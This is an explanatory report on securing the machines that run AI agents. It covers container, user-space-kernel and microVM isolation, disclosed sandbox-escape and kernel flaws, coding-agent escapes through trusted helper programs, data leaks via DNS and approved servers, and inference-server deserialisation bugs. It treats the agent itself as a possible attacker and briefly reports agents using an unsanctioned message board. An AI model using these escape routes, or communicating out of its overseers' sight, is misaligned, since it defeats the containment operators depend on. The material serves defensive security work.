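# Securing the Computers That Run AI Agents

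## The machines that run AI agents and the barriers around them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop by calling tools, such as a command shell or a web client. The model only produces text, which ordinary software turns into actions on ordinary computers, such as a developer's laptop, a rented server or a rack in a data centre. Securing an agent therefore largely means securing those computers. Operating-system and cloud engineers developed most of the methods for this before language models could use a shell. Some of these methods work unchanged for agents, but others rely on assumptions that agents violate.

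The *host* is the physical or virtual machine whose operating system runs the workload. An *accelerator* is a processor for AI arithmetic, usually a GPU, with its own memory and driver. A *sandbox* is any restricted environment in which an agent's code runs, and an *escape* occurs when that code gains access to something outside that the sandbox should have blocked. A *tenant* is one of several customers or users sharing a machine. gVisor is an open-source sandbox whose documentation is unusually clear about where sandboxes stop working. Its *Security Model* defines a system's *attack surface* as all the interactions a malicious program can have with that system.

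### One tool call, from model to network

When a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the request goes to the *harness*, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and carries out the tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. It sends the prompt to an *inference server*, the software that loads a model's weights and answers requests for its output. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command. If a tool call is requested, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user message can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final answer.

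Engineers say component A trusts component B when a fault in B is enough to defeat A. Each component the command passes through is one more to trust.

The inference server trusts the model files it loads, the requests it parses and, often, the network around it. The *Security* page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, warns that traffic between machines in a multi-machine deployment is insecure by default. The underlying communication library accepts connections from anywhere without checks. An operator can require an API key, but the key covers only part of the server's web interface, and anyone who can reach the rest can run or pause the model. These are documented design choices, not bugs, and they are safe only if someone has put a firewall in front of the server.

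The harness receives text and acts on it, but it cannot reliably tell whether a command serves the user's purpose. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every request needs checking. In this analogy, tools correspond to system calls and the harness to the kernel. Many extensible assistants such as OpenClaw, the type of agent the paper studies, fall well short of this. They keep the model, tool execution, memory and file access in one trust domain, and some of their security rules exist only as sentences in the prompt.

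The command runs in the sandbox, which covers only what the operator has put inside it. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds from elsewhere run outside it and have to supply their own guardrails. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written code in a container, but the container has no network isolation by default. The code may therefore be able to reach internal services, including the address from which a cloud machine fetches its own settings.

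Whenever the command opens a file or starts a process, it makes a *system call*, a request to the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices for every program on the host. Its security depends on its own code, all the drivers loaded into it, and the hardware and firmware beneath it.

If the command also downloads a package, the traffic is subject to *egress control*, the rules on which outside addresses a sandbox may contact. A proxy outside the sandbox usually enforces these rules, and putting an address on the allowed list means trusting it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators, says that an agent can send data to any domain the proxy allows, and that a proxy may let through connections to unlisted hosts if it checks only the hostname the client supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. The downloaded text then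 goes into the prompt, where the model reads it along with everything else.

### Containers

A *container* is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of the system. Linux builds containers from three kernel features. A namespace gives processes what appears to be "their own isolated instance of the global resource", according to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*. There are eight types of namespace, including ones for process numbers, mounted filesystems, network devices and user identities. Control groups, or cgroups, limit and monitor how much memory, processor time and other resources a group of processes uses, according to *cgroups(7)*. The third feature, seccomp, filters the system calls that a process may make.

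*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers that remains a good account of the choices, identifies the filter as the most important of these for security. The default filter in Docker, the best-known container software, blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker blocks the io_uring calls, a fast interface for input and output, because vulnerabilities in them can let code break out of a container. It also blocks one family of sockets because of a 2026 flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface.

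A stricter filter would be safer but would break more programs. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls to run without trouble. An agent that installs whatever packages its task requires is close to the worst case for a strict filter, because nobody can list in advance the calls it will need. Some calls are also hard to filter at all. gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives the example of ioctl, a catch-all call through which programs send device-specific commands to drivers, so permitting it permits a great deal.

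To escape a container, an attacker has to exploit the host's kernel through a system call the filter still allows, or find a mistake in the container's configuration. The gVisor project describes a workload in a standard container as "only one system call away from host compromise". *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on running agents under the cluster manager Kubernetes, concludes that agents which execute generated code need stronger isolation than a standard container. It names a user-space kernel and a lightweight virtual machine as two mature options.

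### User-space kernels

A *user-space kernel* is a program that handles a container's system calls so that few of them reach the host's kernel. In gVisor this program is the Sentry, a reimplementation of the Linux interface in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. When a sandboxed process requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host's kernel. Other requests lead the Sentry to make its own calls to the host's kernel, but it never forwards the sandboxed program's call or its arguments directly.

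The Sentry also runs under a tight filter. In the default setup it cannot create new sockets on the host, and a companion process called the Gofer supplies its files. An attacker therefore has to exploit the Sentry and then, from inside that confinement, the host's kernel. The Sentry and the kernel share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to work against both.

gVisor intercepts system calls and page faults and nothing else. Side channels, which infer another program's data from effects such as timing in a shared processor, remain open, and the project refers users to the host kernel and hardware vendors for defences.

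### Virtual machines and microVMs

A full virtual machine gives the workload its own complete kernel, running on virtual hardware. On Linux, KVM and a virtual machine monitor usually provide this hardware. KVM is a part of the host's kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation features, and the monitor is an ordinary program that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. Designers of such systems assume that hostile code will take over the guest kernel. An attacker who does this controls the inside of the virtual machine, but to escape it they must exploit a flaw in the monitor's imitation devices, in KVM or in the processor.

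The amount of code this involves varies widely. Agache and colleagues report that QEMU, the standard monitor, has over 1.4 million lines and emulates more than 40 devices, and that KVM adds another 120,000 lines. A *microVM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices. Firecracker, the monitor that Amazon built for microVMs, has about 50,000 lines and offers network, disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It presents storage to the guest as raw blocks rather than files because the engineers wanted to keep large, complex filesystem code out of the guest's reach. A wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker itself to 24 system calls and 30 kinds of ioctl command. An attacker who breaks the monitor therefore still has to defeat the host's kernel from inside a second sandbox.

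Sources disagree about whether a microVM is safer than a user-space kernel such as gVisor. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, and calls this the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for the purpose. The gVisor project argues, in effect, that using virtualisation hardware does not by itself make a system safer, since imitating a device can involve more complicated code than answering a system call. Anthropic's guide rates both "Excellent (with correct setup)". A microVM seems safer than a full virtual machine to the extent that less reachable code means fewer reachable bugs. Design alone does not establish whether a microVM is safer than gVisor, and the configuration of a particular deployment probably matters more.

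### Trusted execution environments

Unlike the barriers above, which protect the host from the workload, a *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a region whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, on Intel and Nvidia hardware, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, and detects tampering. Nvidia extends the protection to the GPU and to the links between chips. A remote party can check this setup through attestation, a hardware-backed report of the software and configuration the machine started with. These protections hide the model's weights and the users' prompts from the cloud company's staff and from anyone who has broken into the host.

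These protections do not contain an agent. If it runs inside the protected region, the encryption covers its activity too, and code trying to get out faces roughly the same virtual machine barrier as before. Operators often pair an agent with a supervisor, a program that applies the file and network rules and keeps the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both run in the same protected machine, an agent that takes control of the machine's kernel can take control of the supervisor too. Airlock gives each its own protected machine and routes all the agent's network and file traffic through the supervisor's. An attacker then has to defeat the supervisor's software, or else the processor and its firmware. The design still cannot determine the intent behind an action that the rules permit, and attestation cannot prove that software which was clean at startup has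 remained so.

### Four attackers

An *outsider* starts with only a network connection and looks for a service they can reach, such as an inference server without a firewall or an interface that doesn't check passwords. Sandboxing the agent's tools doesn't prevent this kind of attack if the server beside the sandbox is open to the internet.

A *malicious tenant* is allowed to run code on the machine but wants to steal other tenants' data or take control of the host. Cloud companies know this attacker well. Amazon's Lambda service runs hundreds or thousands of microVMs on one machine, with code from many customers, and Amazon built Firecracker to provide strong isolation at that density.

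The *third party who plants instructions* writes text that the agent will read, in a web page, an email or a code repository's README file, and counts on the model to follow it. This attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, requires no direct access to the machine. Pirch and colleagues consider it infeasible, for the foreseeable future, to make models resistant to such manipulation. All four agents they tested put trusted and untrusted data in the same context, so the model receives the planted text alongside the user's instructions. If the attack works, the attacker can use any of the agent's capabilities.

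The fourth attacker is *the agent itself, acting against its limits*. A US government request for information in the Federal Register (2026) treats this as a separate class of risk from manipulated inputs and models with planted backdoors. The class covers uncompromised models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in its own sandbox, used an unsanctioned message board during one week in July 2026.

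*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, argues that it does not matter why an agent turns hostile, and assumes in every case an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. That seems right for the design of the barrier, because a kernel receives the same system calls either way. It is less convincing for the rest of a defence, because cleaning up or isolating untrusted text may stop a planted instruction but will not stop an agent that breaks rules to complete the task its user set.

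### Code execution as the starting point

In a conventional break-in, the hard part is often getting any code to run on the target. The attacker needs a flaw in an exposed service, a stolen password or a deceived employee. Flaws in the kernel become useful only once the attacker can run code, when they can provide a way to take control of the machine. For example, the Linux bug known as Dirty Cow gave a program already running on the machine control over memory that belonged to the system.

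An agent with a shell can already run code on its machine, and its operator cannot remove that ability because the product depends on it. From the start, the agent, or whoever steers it, can therefore try to exploit any kernel flaw that requires "local access". The sandbox has to stop attacks that the network perimeter used to help stop.

Cloud companies have sold the running of strangers' code for years, and most of the barriers described here come from that business. Unlike a typical cloud customer's function, many agents rewrite themselves because of a sentence on a web page and run on a laptop among their owner's private files. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40 per cent of coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. That figure is an indication at best, because the survey was informal and its 80 respondents, 68 of whom used such agents, were recruited largely through Prasakis's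 own networks.

### How AI hosts differ from other servers

GPU drivers are large, they run with the kernel's full privileges, and programs communicate with them mainly through ioctl, the system call that filters handle worst. The smallest barriers avoid this problem by leaving out GPU support. Firecracker's engineers started with code from Google's Chrome OS and deleted the GPU driver. When AWS, Amazon's cloud division, introduced Firecracker, it said the product supported neither accelerators nor hardware passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct access to a physical device.

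This matters little for many agents, because the model can run on one machine and the shell commands on another that has no GPU. It is a problem for inference servers and for agents whose work needs a GPU, such as training a model. In these cases, an operator can let a container use the host's driver, which exposes the driver's code to the workload. Alternatively, the operator can pass the whole device to a virtual machine and rely on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach.

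Accelerators are also expensive, which pushes operators to share them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a shift toward sharing in Nvidia's confidential computing. On the earlier Hopper generation, a tenant who wanted several GPUs received the whole attached group, and the links between the GPUs were private to that tenant. On the newer B300 systems, tenants can receive partitions of one, two, four or eight GPUs, while the host continues to manage a switching fabric that all the tenants share. Sharing gives a malicious tenant more ways to attack, and laboratory attacks have shown that code on a GPU can corrupt the GPU's own memory.

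These machines hold data worth stealing. Model weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. Agents also need API keys, account passwords and access to private documents to be useful. Anthropic's guide warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose cloud keys, Git passwords, cluster credentials and private keys, which developers commonly leave in predictable places. It recommends keeping credentials outside the sandbox and having a proxy add them to outgoing requests. *Tracekit Box* goes further by giving its virtual machine only a placeholder for the credential. The proxy substitutes the real value in a single header, only for named hosts, and removes the value from any reply. The agent never holds the key, so it cannot leak it, but it can still misuse whatever the key gives access to.

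The last difference is sustained load. Inference and training can keep a machine busy for days, and fleets of agents start processes and open files far faster than any human user. An *endpoint monitor*, security software that records activity on a host and raises alerts, competes with that work for processor time. Many such monitors on Linux use eBPF, a facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel, and can lose events that arrive faster than they can process them.

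### The kinds of evidence

The evidence comes in five kinds, which differ in weight. Disclosed flaws, which usually have a public identifier called a CVE, show that specific versions of a named component were vulnerable. It is seldom clear from a disclosure whether anyone exploited the flaw, though some were *zero-days*, meaning that no fix was available when someone found or used them. Laboratory attacks prove that a failure is possible under conditions the researchers chose. In controlled tests, evaluators put agents into purpose-built sandboxes and count the escapes, and the count depends heavily on which weaknesses the builders left in. Incidents are the only direct evidence from working systems, but much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies concerned, and escapes that nobody notices go unrecorded. Engineering measurements, such as the overhead a barrier adds or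 the number of events a monitor drops, are the most exact, but each applies to one machine under one workload.

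## Disclosed flaws in containers, GPU toolkits and agent sandboxes

Code can get out of a sandbox in three ways. The barrier itself may have a bug, such as a kernel flaw that code can reach through a permitted system call. A privileged helper, meaning a program outside the barrier with more rights than the code inside, may act on something the sandboxed code controls. Or the code may misuse an allowed channel, for instance by sending private data out through an approved server. These problems need different repairs, because a kernel patch does not fix an unsafe helper or a channel that leaks data.

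### NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

A container cannot use a GPU until software on the host connects it to the driver. For Nvidia GPUs, the *NVIDIA Container Toolkit* does this, running on the host with full privileges whenever a GPU container starts. The toolkit has to process container images, the packaged files and settings from which containers start, and strangers may have built those images.

AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes CVE-2024-0132 as a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, meaning that an attacker can change something after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. An attacker could use a specially built image to reach the host's filesystem. The flaw affects versions of Nvidia's toolkit up to 1.16.1 in their default configuration. Its severity is 9.0 on CVSS, a ten-point scale based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. Nvidia's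 fix in version 1.16.2 was incomplete. A similar timing flaw, CVE-2025-23359, let attackers bypass the fix in versions up to 1.17.3. It has a severity of 8.3, and Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.4.

Wiz, the cloud security company that found CVE-2025-23266, traces the flaw in its July 2025 report *NVIDIAScape* to the way the toolkit starts one of its own setup programs. The flaw involves no race. The common standard for containers lets tools register *hooks*, which are programs that run at fixed points in a container's life. The toolkit registered a hook to prepare Nvidia's computing libraries for the new container, and this hook ran as a privileged process on the host.

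Every Linux process starts with a set of environment variables, named settings that it normally inherits from whatever launched it. Certain variables change which code a program loads when it starts. A container image can also define environment variables. Some types of hook start without the image's variables, but the type Nvidia used inherits them unless configured otherwise. The hook also used the container's filesystem as its working directory, which gave it easy access to files from the image. An attacker's image could therefore make the hook load the attacker's code and run it with full control of the host.

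The toolkit's design relied on an image's settings affecting only programs inside the container. Namespaces and system-call filters could not help, because they restrict the container's processes and the hook was not one of them. A memory-safe programming language would not have helped either, because the flaw does not corrupt memory.

Wiz gives the severity as 9.0 and lists all versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, but those before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only when they use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to container software. CDI was the only configuration the 2024 flaw did not affect, so operators who had switched to it for safety were exposed to this one. Version 1.17.8 fixes the flaw. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the hook with the `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` setting.

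Sources disagree on whether version 25.3.1 of Nvidia's GPU Operator, a package that installs the toolkit across a cluster, is vulnerable. Wiz lists it as vulnerable, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as fixed. Wiz's own instructions for installing the patched toolkit are for users of versions before 25.3.1, which fits better with 25.3.1 being fixed. Checking the version of the toolkit itself avoids relying on either listing.

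The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) quotes Nvidia's advisory, which confirms that an attacker could run code "with elevated permissions" through the hooks. The number of exposed machines is much less clear. Wiz writes of "thousands of organizations" and a systemic risk to AI, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. Wiz, which Google owns, also sells a product that finds vulnerable copies of the toolkit, and its report includes a ready-made search for customers. Most disclosures about AI infrastructure come from firms with similar interests. Those interests are a reason for caution about claims of scale and urgency, though they give little reason to doubt a flaw the manufacturer has patched.

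The danger is greatest for cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, because a malicious customer who takes over the host can reach the models and data of every other customer on it. Wiz reports that it had earlier used similar container escapes to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean. Where each customer has a separate virtual machine, the flaw gives an attacker much less, because the host they take over is their own virtual machine. An agent already inside a running container also gains little from the flaw unless it can build or choose the image for another GPU container, as many coding agents can.

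The toolkit's next serious flaw was another race condition. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a time-of-check time-of-use problem that affects versions up to 1.19.0 and could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. Version 1.19.1 fixes it, and Red Hat offers no interim measure that meets its standards. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722* (2026) gives a severity of 8.5 and a publication date of 1 July 2026. OffSeq, a threat-tracking service, had found no report of exploitation by mid-November, but it warns that a missing report "is not evidence of safety". Its page lists no fixed version, so an operator relying on it alone would not learn that an update exists.

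### Flaws in the shared kernel

A standard container depends on the host's kernel, and 2026 was a bad year for Linux kernel flaws. The best known is Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, in the kernel's cryptographic interface, which Docker's default filter now blocks. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* warns that it affects every kernel from version 4.14, released in 2017, if the relevant modules are available. Researchers confirmed it on current versions of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE. The remedy is to install the distribution's kernel update and reboot, which interrupts work on a busy inference host.

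The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists whether attackers have used each flaw. It marks Copy Fail as actively exploited, and marks Dirty Frag and Dirty Decrypt, two kernel flaws that it dates to the day after Copy Fail, as not exploited. Attack code for all three is public. "Not exploited" can only mean that nobody has reported an attack, but the contrast suggests that neither a flaw's severity nor public attack code is a good guide to whether attackers will use it.

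Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* covers CVE-2026-53362, another kernel flaw, in the code that handles IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. Red Hat rates it "Important". A user inside a container could take full control of the host and bypass SELinux, a set of additional access rules that administrators often use as a second line of defence. SELinux is part of the kernel, so it depends on the rest of the kernel being sound. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 is vulnerable. AlmaLinux (2026), a free distribution closely related to Red Hat's, fixed its version 10 in kernel 6.12.0-211.29.1, but its preview edition had no patched kernel when the advisory came out, so users of that edition needed a temporary workaround.

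TuxCare, which sells kernel patches that need no reboot, describes Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) as an escape from a KVM virtual machine to its host. It warns that even hosts not used for virtual machines are at risk if ordinary users can open the kernel's virtualisation device, because a user could start a guest, take full control inside it and attack the host's kernel from there. Agents with access to that device, perhaps so they can test software in a virtual machine, could attack the host the same way. Fixed kernels and live patches have come out separately for each distribution.

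### PwnEscape

CVE-2026-99999, which its finder named PwnEscape, let code escape from a virtual machine. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo places the flaw in the host's ordinary networking code, which handles packets after they leave the guest. The escape required no flaw in the virtual machine monitor, KVM or the processor.

Linux often passes a packet along before filling in its checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors. The packet carries the location where the kernel should later write the checksum, and a guest can influence that location for packets it sends. The host's kernel checked a packet's address header before writing the checksum. Yibelo found that the location could fall inside the header itself, so the write would change fields that the kernel had already approved and the code assumed would stay the same.

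Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, found the flaw during a public challenge to break Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs each customer's code in its own Firecracker microVM. Vercel (2026) offered rewards from a $1 million pool and required a live demonstration rather than an argument from the source code alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the code analysis under human direction, and the team had its first result within three days.

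According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), Vercel confirmed that a guest on its production system could read the host's memory, about 32 bytes per packet, for as long as it kept sending packets. Crashing the host and running code on it worked only on the researcher's own machines, which copied Vercel's setup. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had demonstrated reading a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo's November follow-up, *Firecracker VM Escape*, reports going from a Firecracker microVM to full control of its host, again on a setup built to show the flaw.

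The kernel's maintainers rated PwnEscape 9.3. That score is hard to compare with NVIDIAScape's 9.0, because the people who fill in CVSS records classify similar attacks differently. Both attacks start with the attacker's own code or image on the target machine, but PwnEscape is listed as local and NVIDIAScape as reachable from a neighbouring network. A team that patches "network" flaws before "local" ones would get the order wrong on machines where agents run code all day.

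Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat repaired the flaw with a change to the mainline kernel. In five places, the kernel now checks whether the note points into an IPv4 header and, if it does, doesn't complete the checksum. Tsirkin calls the change "a defence in depth measure" and says a fuller check belongs at the point where packets enter the kernel, so related flaws may remain. No one has reported an attack outside the research.

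PwnEscape also makes it harder to rank sandboxes by their security records. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products on six properties, including CVE history and patch speed, and concludes that no single property is enough to judge a sandbox. A flaw in the host's networking code would not count against Firecracker or Vercel in a CVE history, because the CVE belongs to Linux. Yibelo, whose firm sells penetration tests, found no misconfiguration in Vercel's system and considers it better hardened than the industry norm.

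### Coding agents and the programs that trust their files

An agent on a developer's laptop may not need a kernel flaw to get around its sandbox. In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings on four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) explains that in nearly all the findings, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote or reached something that a trusted program outside then acted on.

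One of the Cursor findings shows the pattern. Python projects often contain their own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's sandbox let the agent change files in the project folder, including the interpreter. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox and launched any interpreter it found in order to identify it. An agent that had replaced the interpreter could therefore run its own code with the user's full rights. Each part worked as intended. The mistake was to assume that an agent that can write only inside the project cannot affect the rest of the machine.

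Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, goes through the findings with their fixes and the vendors' answers:

| Product | What the agent could write or reach | What acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Settings for hooks, commands that run at set moments | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Cursor | A Git folder under an unexpected name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
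| Cursor | The project's Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex CLI | Git's settings, through a pre-approved command | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The control connection of Docker | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; Google's team pointed to its documentation |
| Antigravity | An editor task that starts when a project opens | The editor's task runner | Downgraded by Google; no fix listed |
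| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox left open | The macOS application launcher | Downgraded by Google; no fix listed |

The last of these is closer to a broken barrier. Antigravity's sandbox profile on macOS allowed everything by default and then blocked particular operations, so its developers had to anticipate every dangerous feature in the operating system. Cohen and colleagues recommend starting with a profile that denies everything it does not explicitly allow.

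The Codex finding concerns the list of commands that may run without the user's approval. Codex treated one Git command as safe because it is usually used to display information. With certain arguments, the command could also write a file that changed what Git did the next time it ran. OpenAI patched the flaw and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Slides from the security conference Black Hat Asia (2026) describe a related problem in Gemini CLI on Windows. The tool checked a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language, by listing the commands in it. But PowerShell is also a full programming language, and a program written in it can start another without using anything the checker identifies as a command. Like Codex, Gemini CLI judged commands by their name or form rather than their effects, so a harmless-looking line could launch a program that the checker missed.

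Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository containing planted instructions. This argument about likelihood has some merit, but it seems weaker for coding agents than for older software, since people use coding agents partly to open unfamiliar repositories. Miner, who advises schools, gives the example of starter projects and online tutorials that students open in class. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched and Google downgraded the two reports it received. Miner's more detailed account describes fixes from only two vendors, Cursor and OpenAI, and OpenAI did not treat the Docker finding as a flaw to repair.

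That Docker finding is partly a dispute about who is responsible. Docker's background service runs with high privileges and starts containers for any program allowed to connect to it. An agent with that access can request a privileged container that has access to the user's home directory. A vendor can say that the user chose to install Docker and give the agent access, and that its documentation covers the risk. But a user who turns on a sandbox probably doesn't expect the agent to be able to escape it through Docker.

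Updating the tools fixes these specific flaws. The general problem is harder because editors, test runners and version-control programs all treat project files as instructions, and their designers expected people to write and review those files. Miner points out that in one Cursor case, the dangerous settings file was named after a rival product, Claude, whose format Cursor had adopted for convenience. Nobody maintains a complete list of files that can cause a program to run. Cohen and colleagues suggest applying the agent's restrictions to these helper programs too, and asking for approval when an agent changes anything that can trigger one. They also recommend monitoring the handover from agent to helper, which Pillar's own product does.

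CVE counts are a poor measure of how common such flaws are. The Black Hat slides list command-injection flaws, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that the tool runs. Two of the four listed in Claude Code received CVEs, but none of the nine listed across Cursor, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Kiro did. A vendor that requests a CVE for every flaw can therefore appear to have more flaws than one that fixes them quietly.

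Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents that users can extend with "kits". A malicious kit that a developer had approved once could send the developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker seems to have assumed that a single approval settled what a kit could do with the keys. Version 0.55.0 fixes the flaw. Endor Labs sells tools for securing code written by AI.

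### Data leaving through allowed channels

When a program looks up an internet name, the domain name system (DNS) can pass the query to a server run by the name's owner. The program can put a little data in the name it looks up, and the server can send some back in its answer. A program in a sandbox that blocks every connection but still answers name lookups can therefore exchange data with an outside server.

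Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, demonstrated this with AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, and also found a way for credentials to leak. Hadad works for Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, the security firm BeyondTrust similarly found that AgentCore's code interpreter could exchange messages with an outside server in "Sandbox mode", even though general internet access was off. Amazon's documentation now describes the mode as having "limited external network access" and mentions name lookups. This corrects the assumption that the mode has no external access, but the channel remains open, so anyone who needs to stop leaks has to restrict lookups by other means.

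Vercel does filter lookups. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes a firewall that runs on the host, where code in the microVM cannot alter it. The firewall checks each destination's name and address against the customer's allowlist. If both pass, it normally lets the encrypted connection through without reading the contents.

In October 2026 AIR, an AI security startup, announced a way around this allowlist. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that it relies on how servers process digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. An agent sends a specially made certificate to an approved server. While processing it, that server sends a request containing the stolen data to a second server, which the attacker controls. The sandbox never contacts the attacker, so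 all of its traffic is permitted under the firewall's rules, which were based on the assumption that data sent to an approved server would stay there.

Smalley's report gives no severity score, CVE or list of affected versions, and no fix existed when the report was published. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it did not know how to repair the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley. Hoffman had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw but could not rule it out. He believed the flaw had existed for a long time.

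Hoffman also described the finding as proof that an agent "going rogue" can escape a standard hardened sandbox, which is true only in a limited sense. The attack leaks information, but the agent's code stays in the microVM. The attack also needs an approved server that handles certificates in a way that allows it, and the damage depends on what the agent could read. Vercel can keep credentials outside the sandbox, but source code and customer records are harder to protect this way because the agent usually needs to read them to do its job.

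Vercel itself might accept the word "escape" for AIR's attack. Two months before AIR's announcement, Tuttle argued that a network bypass can count as an escape, and gave the example of an attacker turning a trusted package service into a relay. AIR's attack uses an approved server in a similar way. Customers can reduce the risk by approving fewer destinations.

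## Disclosed flaws in inference servers

A sandbox around an agent's shell does not protect the machine that runs the model, which holds the model's weights and the prompts of everyone using it. Kane (2026), in *LLMs could control their host machines by exploiting inference engines*, adds that this machine has enough computing power to run a frontier model and better access to the rest of the data centre than an ordinary computer on the internet. Remote code execution (RCE), the ability to run code on a machine from afar, gives an attacker all of this. Criminals have already used exposed AI servers to mine cryptocurrency, but most public information about flaws in the server software comes from researchers who went looking for them.

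### From request to reply

A request reaches the inference server as text, sometimes with images or other data attached. The server decodes the attachments and converts the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model processes. The largest models need several GPUs, so a scheduler divides the work among processes called workers, which may run on different machines and exchange messages constantly. The workers generate the reply one token at a time. The server then converts the tokens back to text and searches it for tool calls, which it turns into structured data for the harness.

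Researchers have found flaws at every stage of an inference server's operation. Servers have run code from model files during startup. Worker processes have accepted messages from unknown senders and run code hidden in them. Decoders have mishandled data from clients, and error messages have revealed internal memory addresses to clients. A parser has also executed text that the model wrote.

Several of these flaws involve *deserialisation*. A program converts an object into bytes to save it to disk or send it to another program, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from those bytes. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as data, and the program that loads it carries out those instructions. Whoever writes the pickle can therefore choose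 code for that program to run. JSON and msgpack, two of the alternatives CERT/CC recommends, describe only data.

### Messages between workers

In 2024 researchers at Oligo, a company that sells software for monitoring running applications, noticed that Meta's Llama Stack unpickled messages straight from the network. The messages came through ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between programs, over connections that required no password. The code was safe only if nothing except other worker processes could connect. Meta replaced pickle with JSON that October. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw (CVE-2024-50050), 6.3 (medium) and 9.3 (critical).

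Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server also contained nearly the same code, in some cases because developers had copied whole files. SGLang's vulnerable file began with a comment that it was "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both. Developers copied the file for its speed, and their versions kept its assumption about who could connect.

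The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Modular switched to msgpack (CVE-2025-60455). Nvidia added an HMAC, a code computed from each message and a shared secret, so workers can reject messages from anyone without the secret (CVE-2025-23254). vLLM moved its users to a newer engine that didn't have the flaw (CVE-2025-30165). When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

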